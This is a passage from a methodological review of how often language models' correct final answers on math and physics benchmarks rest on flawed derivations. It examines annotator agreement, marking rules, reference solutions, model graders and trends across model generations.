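This may explain part of the difference in kappa, but not all of it. Raters choosing among several steps rarely agree by chance, and the two training figures imply chance agreement of only about 6%. The researchers had also removed the data of four of the 21 raters, whose agreement with others was below 75%, and then measured agreement on the same problems, which they acknowledge slightly inflates the result. The observed agreement rates, 92% and 87%, are much closer than the kappas.

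### The solutions that ProcessBench discarded

Zheng and colleagues began with three annotators per solution and added up to two more until three of them gave the same label. The label was either the number of the first wrong step or "no errors". For the solutions that the researchers kept, the table shows how often the first three annotators agreed and how often it took all five.

| Benchmark | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: needed five | Sound: first three agreed | Sound: needed five |
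|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

Agreement is lower for flawed solutions partly because annotators had to mark the same step. If they marked steps 2, 3 and 3, all three considered the solution flawed, but this counts as a disagreement in the table. For a sound solution, they only had to agree that there was no error.

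The columns for flawed solutions also include solutions with wrong final answers, which make up 200 of the 207 flawed solutions on GSM8K and 500 of the 759 on Omni-MATH. The figures therefore don't measure how often annotators agreed about flaws in solutions with correct final answers. If DeepMind's explanation is right, annotators may have agreed less often on those.

Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution if no three of its five annotators gave it the same label, which removed about 30% of all solutions. Counting the discarded ones, the first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of solutions.

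The discards make the flawed shares less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. On Omni-MATH, 259 of the 500 answer-correct solutions that remained were flawed, or 51.8%. If the researchers also discarded 30% of the answer-correct solutions there, they started with about 714 and discarded 214. The share among all 714 would depend on how many of those 214 were flawed:

- if none were flawed, 259 ÷ 714 = 36%
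- if all were flawed, (259 + 214) ÷ 714 = 66%

The 95% interval of 47% to 56% reflects only the random choice of solutions, so it is much narrower than this range. Calculated the same way, the range is 2% to 32% for GSM8K, 13% to 43% for MATH and 23% to 53% for OlympiadBench. The ranges overlap between neighboring benchmarks but not between GSM8K and Omni-MATH.

These limits assume that discards were spread evenly, which they probably were not. Annotators disagreed more about harder problems, so the discard rate on Omni-MATH was probably above 30%, which would widen its range. But Zheng and colleagues found that solutions with wrong answers were especially likely to need extra annotators. If the discards were concentrated among those solutions, fewer answer-correct solutions were lost and the range would be narrower.

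The true Omni-MATH share is more likely to be in the upper half of the range than near 36%. The researchers kept a solution as sound if three of five annotators found no error, but kept one as flawed only if three marked the same step. They could therefore discard a solution that all five considered flawed, for example if the annotators marked steps 2, 2, 4, 4 and 5. Publishing the original labels for the discarded solutions would show how often this happened.

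### Agreeing on a flaw but not on the step

Yeadon and colleagues measured these two kinds of agreement separately in a pilot for their physics study. Six annotators independently judged 18 solutions. The figures below are the fraction of annotator pairs that gave the same judgment.

| Judgment | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 0.859 |
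| First wrong step, within one step | 0.643 |
| First wrong step, exactly | 0.434 |

The flawed share depends only on whether a solution contains an error, so the low agreement on the exact step matters less for it than for training reward models on step labels or testing whether a model can locate a mistake. However, the 0.859 agreement figure is not corrected for chance, and the 18 solutions were not limited to those with correct answers.

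When the annotators discussed their results, they found that they disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a solution tries an approach and then abandons it, because a failed attempt can be seen as either an error or ordinary problem solving. For the main study, Yeadon and colleagues decided that an annotator should not mark a solution that applies conservation of energy correctly, finds that it doesn't help, and tries something else. If the solution applies conservation of energy incorrectly, the annotator should mark the false claim even though the solution later drops it.

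That decision raised the flawed share from 10.4% to 15.6%, because it counted eight solutions that had correct answers and whose false step was exploratory or later corrected.

Annotators can also disagree about which of several errors to mark. In one example from the training material, step 2 of a solution gives an object's release height as 2R, although the problem gives it as R. A separate error in step 7 determines the numerical answer. Someone looking for the cause of the wrong answer would mark step 7, but under the rule, annotators should mark the earliest false claim, which is in step 2. Yeadon and colleagues also found that either of two adjacent steps was often a defensible choice.

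In the pilot, annotators also rated each solution's coherence and classified errors by type, but neither judgment was of much use. They chose the same coherence rating 92.2% of the time, so it hardly distinguished one solution from another, and they put 74.5% of errors into two of the available types. The researchers dropped both questions. This result is a reason to be cautious about breakdowns by error type in other studies.

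In the main study, the physicists and the debating language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author then set 42 of the 237 labels in the final dataset: 16 of the 24 for flawed solutions with correct answers (67%) and 26 of the other 213 (12%). The labels that determine the flawed share therefore depended most on one person's judgment.

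### Reviewing labels instead of comparing them

Some studies used several annotators without measuring how often they agreed when working independently. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains human labels for every step of 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the IMO and the Putnam. Most of the solutions were for open-ended problems that answer matching can't grade. The labels went through one round of annotation and three rounds of review, but the paper gives no agreement rate.

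Grading was slow even for people with suitable training. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review it, and the longest took up to four hours. If the 63 minutes cover all three reviews, the total for 200 solutions is 510 hours, which matches the paper's figure of more than 500 hours. Each review would then have taken about 21 minutes, much less than grading a solution from scratch.

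A reviewer who starts from an existing label can correct an oversight, but may also accept a questionable verdict they would not have reached alone. Repeated review probably makes the final labels more accurate, but it does not show how much they would change if a different group of annotators started from scratch. Guo and colleagues also used three successive reviews by different experts and report no agreement rate, so it is unclear how much their 50.4% flawed share depends on who did the marking.

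The instructions for Hard2Verify are unusually detailed about missing arguments. If a solution handles a second case only with the phrase "by a similar argument", annotators must check that the first argument applies. If it does, they accept the step even though the details are missing. If a case is stated for all positive numbers but proved only for positive integers, they mark the conclusion of that case as wrong. When a proof omits a case, there is no faulty sentence to mark, so they mark the last step.

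The instructions also tell annotators to mark a step wrong if it relies on an earlier error. In the example given, a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. This rule increases the number of wrong steps but wouldn't change the share of solutions that contain at least one.

Human annotators applied the standard strictly. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples spread out. The annotators objected that the solution skipped a case and didn't state exactly which estimate it took from the theorem or how it chose a number n. A reader following Yeadon's rule would not have marked the missing details about the estimate and n if the claim was true.

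### What a reference solution may change

Most of these annotators had a reference solution. DeepMind's raters and the annotators for ProcessBench and MathOlympiadEval saw one, and CHAMP wrote its own. Guo and colleagues also gave their annotators the results of the answer check.

A reference solution can help an annotator notice that a model's solution has skipped the hard part of a proof, or confirm that an unfamiliar step is valid. But an annotator who relies on it too much could mark a valid alternative as wrong. Hard2Verify warns in its instructions that the reference is only one possible approach.

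Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the final answer is correct could make an annotator less suspicious of the derivation. If so, the study's reported share of flawed derivations is too low, and the same could be true of any other study whose annotators knew the answer.

The available experiments tested language models rather than people as checkers. Mao and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo look for the first wrong step in the CHAMP solutions, with and without a reference solution. These figures are for solutions written without hints.

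| Checker | Sound solutions accepted, without and with reference | First wrong step found, without and with reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% → 90.3% | 16.3% → 19.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.1% → 80.6% | 21.6% → 28.1% |

The reference prevented many false alarms but helped much less with finding errors. Both models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models and even weaker evidence about trained mathematicians.

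Yeadon and colleagues tested eight newer models and gave them only a reference answer, with a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The share of solutions that the models flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points among those with wrong answers, but fell by 8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0) among flawed solutions with correct answers. Most of the improvement apparently came from comparing answers, which can't reveal a flaw when the answers match.

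A further experiment tested this directly by giving seven of the models solutions with wrong answers and telling them that those answers were known to be correct. The models flagged these solutions 65.9 points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a model had identified the exact first wrong step without seeing any answer. When shown a false answer that matched the solution's, it accepted the solution in 98 of those cases (55.4%), compared with two when shown the true answer.

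Annotators reading answer-correct solutions always see a final answer that matches the reference. If people react as these models did, the human studies have underestimated the share with flawed derivations. But people may be less easily swayed, and a full reference solution lets them compare steps as well as answers. Researchers could test this by having two groups of annotators mark the same answer-correct solutions, one with the reference and one without.

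ProcessBench's annotators judged fewer than 1% of solutions to be error-free despite a wrong answer. This low figure is little evidence that they rarely missed flaws in solutions with correct answers. They could see from the reference when an answer was wrong, so they knew to keep looking for an error, but they had no such prompt when the answer was correct.

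## How the share changes with difficulty and model generation

Most published shares of flawed derivations can't be compared because the annotators followed such different rules. The table lists the main results that rest at least partly on human labels and briefly describes what the annotators rejected. Where a row covers several problem sets or models, the shares are in the same order.

| Study | Problems | Models (year) | What annotators rejected | Flawed share |
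|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GSM8K | LaMDA 137B (2022) | Wrong reasoning, but not minor imperfections | 2–4% |
| Uesato and colleagues | GSM8K | DeepMind 70B systems (2022) | False statements | 3.4–19.8% |
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | MATH levels 1–3; levels 4–5 | Minerva 62B (2022) | Incorrect or incomplete reasoning | 3%; 23% |
| Mao and colleagues | CHAMP | GPT-3.5; GPT-4; GPT-4 Turbo; PaLM 2 Medium (2023) | Objective mistakes | 83%; 68%; 61%; 92% |
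| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K; MATH; OlympiadBench; Omni-MATH | Twelve Llama and Qwen models (2024) | False steps and missing justifications | 3.5%; 18.8%; 32.2%; 51.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | AIME | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B (2024) | Gaps and errors, except minor ones | 16% |
| Guo and colleagues | Chinese preliminaries; OpenMathReasoning; IMO | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B (2025) | Any step that does not follow | 46%; 42%; 100% |
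| Yuan and colleagues | MATH; AIME; AMC; OlympiadBench | Two Qwen3 4B models, pooled (2025) | Errors, gaps and unchecked conditions | 14%; 41%; 45%; 53% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 32 selected questions | GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 Pro; Claude 4 Sonnet; o4-mini (2025) | Errors, gaps and unchecked conditions | 14%; 30%; 42%; 48% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | AIME, HMMT and two other contests | Gemini 2.5 Pro; o3 (2025) | Missing arguments and serious errors | 8–9%; about a third |
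| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics questions | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | False claims only | 15.6% |

Shares in the same row are the safest to compare, because one group of annotators applied one rule to all of them. CHAMP is a partial exception, since each model worked on different problems.

Comparisons between rows can suggest trends that aren't real. On OlympiadBench, the share is 32.2% for models from 2024 and 53% for models from 2025, but the 2025 models have only 4 billion parameters, and the annotators who graded them also rejected solutions for using an operation without checking that it was allowed. On MATH, Minerva's overall estimate of 8% is lower than the later figures, but Minerva answered only 27.6% of the problems, and most of its correct answers were probably to easier ones.

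### The rise with difficulty

Within a single study, the share of correct answers that rest on flawed derivations is usually higher for harder problems. This holds for Minerva on MATH, for the four benchmarks in ProcessBench, and for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that Wang and colleagues tested on MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH.

Each study kept its rule fixed, so a change of rule can't explain the rise. However, harder problems may require more justification under the same rule.

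The share of correct answers with flawed derivations also rises with difficulty in MathOlympiadEval. Annotators rejected the derivations for 46 of the 104 correct answers to its Chinese and OpenMathReasoning problems, and for all 13 correct answers to its IMO problems. The share follows difficulty less reliably between sets of similar difficulty, such as the AMC and AIME problems that Yuan and colleagues used.

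### Why harder problems should have a higher share

Some simple arithmetic shows why the share should rise with difficulty. Let v be the chance that a model writes a sound solution, and let g be the chance that an unsound attempt still ends in the correct answer. Out of all attempts, a fraction v are sound and a fraction g(1 − v) are flawed but reach the correct answer. Assuming that every sound solution has the correct answer,

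flawed share = g(1 − v) ÷ (v + g(1 − v))

The table shows the result for two values of g.

| Chance of a sound solution (v) | Flawed share if g = 0.1 | Flawed share if g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 60% | 6% | 21% |
| 30% | 19% | 48% |
| 10% | 47% | 78% |

In the g = 0.1 column, unsound attempts are equally likely to succeed on easy and hard problems. The share rises only because models produce fewer sound solutions and more unsound attempts on harder problems.

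The ratio of correct answers with flawed derivations to those with sound ones is g × (1 − v) ÷ v. When v falls from 95% to 30%, (1 − v) ÷ v grows about 44-fold, so g would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.002 for the flawed share to stay the same.

Lucky answers can therefore become less common on harder problems while the flawed share rises. In MathOlympiadEval, 24 of the 31 unsound attempts at the Chinese problems reached the correct answer, so g was 0.77. On the IMO problems, 13 of 31 did, so g was 0.42. But the models wrote no sound solutions to the IMO problems, so every correct answer rested on a flawed derivation.

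### How often unsound attempts reach the right answer

Studies that report both final-answer accuracy and full-solution accuracy provide enough information to calculate g:

g = (final-answer accuracy − v) ÷ (1 − v)

Here v is the full-solution accuracy. The values below vary widely.

| Models and problems | Final-answer accuracy | Full-solution accuracy (v) | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 62B, MATH | 27.6% | 25% | 0.03 |
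| DeepMind supervised fine-tuning, GSM8K | 77.7% | 69% | 0.28 |
| DeepMind few-shot + final-answer reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 76.5% | 61% | 0.39 |
| PaLM 2 Medium, CHAMP | 19.1% | 1.5% | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5, CHAMP | 34.3% | 6.0% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, CHAMP | 54.4% | 17.6% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CHAMP | 56.7% | 22.4% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, MathOlympiadEval | 80.1% | 39.7% | 0.67 |
| Three 2026 models, physics | 65.0% | 54.9% | 0.22 |

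Guessing could account for all of GPT-3.5's 0.30 on CHAMP, because always giving the most common answer of the right type would score 33.0%. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.44 is higher, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.58, so guessing could account for that too.

Guessing is a much less plausible explanation for the 0.67 in MathOlympiadEval, where the answers include 504 and 61/243. A model would not find these by picking a common number. If it reaches such answers in two thirds of its unsound attempts, many of those attempts are probably mostly valid. Some have a gap in an otherwise good argument, and in the password problem the model derived the answer correctly, then made two errors while checking it.

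The GSM8K values of 0.28 and 0.39 need a similar explanation. Many of the unsound solutions there probably resemble the face-mask one, where the arithmetic is correct but the reason given is false, so their answers are not lucky guesses.

The effect of hints on CHAMP gives some further support. The three GPT models reached the correct answer in 67 of 171 unsound attempts without hints (39%) and in 40 of 138 with hints (29%). The difference is small enough to be chance, but it would make sense if the hints mostly completed derivations that were already close to sound, leaving fewer near misses among the unsound attempts.

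In the step labels that Pandit and colleagues collected, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct at every step.

Recall can also raise g. Yuan and colleagues made their 4-billion-parameter model answer without written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other flawed solutions.

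These percentages suggest that a model can sometimes find a specific answer, such as 809, without deriving it. They are not estimates of g, because 64 candidates is a generous allowance.

### How a marking rule changes both numbers

The value of g depends on the annotators as well as the model. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems. It writes 40 complete solutions, 20 with the right idea but a small gap, and 40 that take a wrong route. All of the first 60 reach the correct answer, and so do 4 of the wrong-route solutions.

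Annotators who excuse small gaps would find 60 sound solutions, which makes g 4/40 (0.10) and the flawed share 4/64 (about 6%). Annotators who reject every gap would find 40 sound solutions, which makes g 24/60 (0.40) and the flawed share 24/64 (about 38%).

The model and its 64 correct answers are the same in both cases, so a strict rule can produce a high flawed share even for a model that rarely guesses.

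It also means that very different models can have similar shares. Half of correct answers rest on flawed derivations when v equals g ÷ (1 + g), which happens at v = 9% if g is 0.1 and at v = 40% if g is 0.67. The 2025 reasoning models may therefore have been better than the 2024 models, even though the shares on Omni-MATH and MathOlympiadEval are both about half. ProcessBench fixed the proportion of correct answers in its sample, so its v and g can't be calculated for comparison.

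### Are newer models sounder?

CHAMP offers some evidence that newer GPT models produce sounder derivations. The share of correct answers with flawed derivations fell from 83% for GPT-3.5 to 61% for GPT-4 Turbo. That drop could be due to chance, since the models gave only 23 and 38 correct answers, respectively. The increase in sound solutions, from 4 of 67 to 15 of 67, is much less likely to be due to chance.

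This is only partly a comparison of generations. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions that Mao and colleagues tested are both labeled June 2023, so GPT-4's advantage reflects a more capable model rather than a later release. GPT-4 Turbo is from November 2023.

The 32-question challenge set allows a better comparison because every model answered the same questions. GPT-5's flawed share was 14%, compared with 48% for o4-mini, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

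| Model | Sound solutions | Unsound attempts | Unsound attempts with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15 | 17 | 11 (65%) |
| o4-mini | 13 | 19 | 12 (63%) |

The value of g is nearly the same for all four models, so when GPT-5 failed to write a sound solution, it was about as likely as the others to reach the correct answer anyway. Its flawed share was lower because it wrote sound solutions more often. The high value of g is unsurprising given how Yuan and colleagues chose the questions.

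This difference, too, is hard to attribute to model generation, because all four models date from 2025 and o4-mini is a small model whose terse solutions may have raised its share.

ProcessBench provides little evidence of a trend in either direction. It covers successive Qwen and Llama versions. Zheng and colleagues saw no model that stood out, but they had too few solutions per model to rule out a moderate difference.

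Guo and colleagues rejected the solutions behind half of the correct answers, which is evidence against the claim that reasoning models had solved the problem by early 2025. No older model's solutions went through the same annotation, so we can't tell from this result whether reasoning models had improved on older ones.

Models from the same generation can also differ greatly, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did in the Open Proof Corpus. In IneqMath, the inequality benchmark that Sheng and colleagues graded with language models, g works out to about 0.20 for o3 and 0.70 for Grok 3 mini. So g is not always as stable across models as it was on the challenge set.

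Models with similar final-answer accuracy can also differ widely in their ability to write a valid argument. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* compares GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all score between 87% and 92% on a 500-problem version of MATH. When they had to write logic proofs that a program could check, they scored 35%, 49% and 94%, respectively. The proof problems have no final answer to guess, so these scores don't measure how often correct answers rest on flawed derivations.

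### What else changes between generations

Researchers tend to replace a benchmark once models solve nearly all of it. The studies in the first table range from grade-school problems in 2022 to olympiad problems in 2025 and expert-level physics in 2026. If researchers keep choosing problems that the latest models often fail, v will stay well below 100%, and the published share may not fall even as models improve.

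Training methods also change between model generations. DeepMind's two majority-voting systems started from the same base model, but their flawed shares differed by eight percentage points. A similar difference between models from different years could come from training methods, without any general improvement in reasoning.

The marking rule can affect the share even more. In the physics study, 15.6% of correct answers contained a false step, but only 1.3% depended on one. A trend line from an earlier study with a different rule to either figure would mostly reflect the difference in rules.

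On a fixed set of problems under a fixed rule, a model that writes sound solutions more often should have a lower flawed share, unless g rises enough to cancel the improvement. If v rises from 30% to 60%, for example, g would have to become 3.5 times as large. Newer models are generally better at writing proofs, so they probably have lower flawed shares on older benchmarks. The human readings are consistent with this but don't establish it, and they aren't a good reason to expect a lower share on problems that newer models still often fail.

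### Why a better grader can look like a worse model

Language models could grade many more solutions than people, but their ability to find flaws has changed along with their ability to solve problems. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* by taking sound solutions to math problems, mostly from GSM8K and MATH, and damaging the reasoning while keeping the answer. They deleted a step, shuffled the steps, removed a condition from the problem or substituted a circular argument.

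Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. OpenAI's o1 detected it in 25.2% of solutions, GPT-5 in 51.6% and Claude Fable 5 in 83.4%.

Suppose that 30% of a model's correct answers have flawed derivations. If graders found natural flaws at these rates and raised no false alarms, the measured share would be about 8% with o1 as the grader, 15% with GPT-5 and 25% with Claude Fable 5. A research team that switched to a newer grader with each generation could see the measured share triple even if the solutions had not changed.

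Even recent graders can accept an empty argument. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the correct answer is 20 trucks. The damaged solution justifies this answer by citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it doesn't contain.

The graders also did worse on the MATH problems than on the GSM8K problems. If the same is true of natural flaws, studies that rely on model graders will underestimate how steeply the flawed share rises with difficulty. Planted flaws may differ from natural ones, though. The 195 volunteers whom Sun and colleagues recruited noticed 74.5% of the flaws overall, but they also struggled with deleted steps, doing little better than chance.

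### The missing comparison

No study in the first table had people apply the same rule to solutions of the same problems from several clearly separated generations of models. A good comparison would give each model the same prompt and hide the models' names from the annotators. It would also use problems published after the newest model's training data ends, so that newer models could not recall more of the answers.

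Annotators should record false steps and missing arguments separately, and note whether the answer depends on them. Readers could then calculate the flawed share under a strict or a lenient rule without a second round of marking. Researchers should also report v and g, because a lower flawed share could mean that a model writes more sound solutions or that its unsound attempts reach the correct answer less often.

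Such a study would need about 290 correct answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share from 30% to 20%. Pandit and colleagues report that marking takes 90 minutes per solution for recent competition problems, so marking each answer once would take about 435 hours per model. Easier problems would take less time, but newer models would make few mistakes on them.

Older models may answer too few hard problems correctly for a reliable comparison with newer ones. Comparing only the problems that every model answers correctly would keep the problems the same, but would favor easy ones. Reporting that comparison alongside the share of all correct answers that rest on flawed derivations would be better.

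Extending ProcessBench would be an easier start. Its problems and labeled solutions are public, so researchers could collect new models' solutions to the same problems and have new annotators label them along with some of the old solutions. If the old solutions received roughly the same labels as before, a change in the flawed share would be much easier to attribute to the models.
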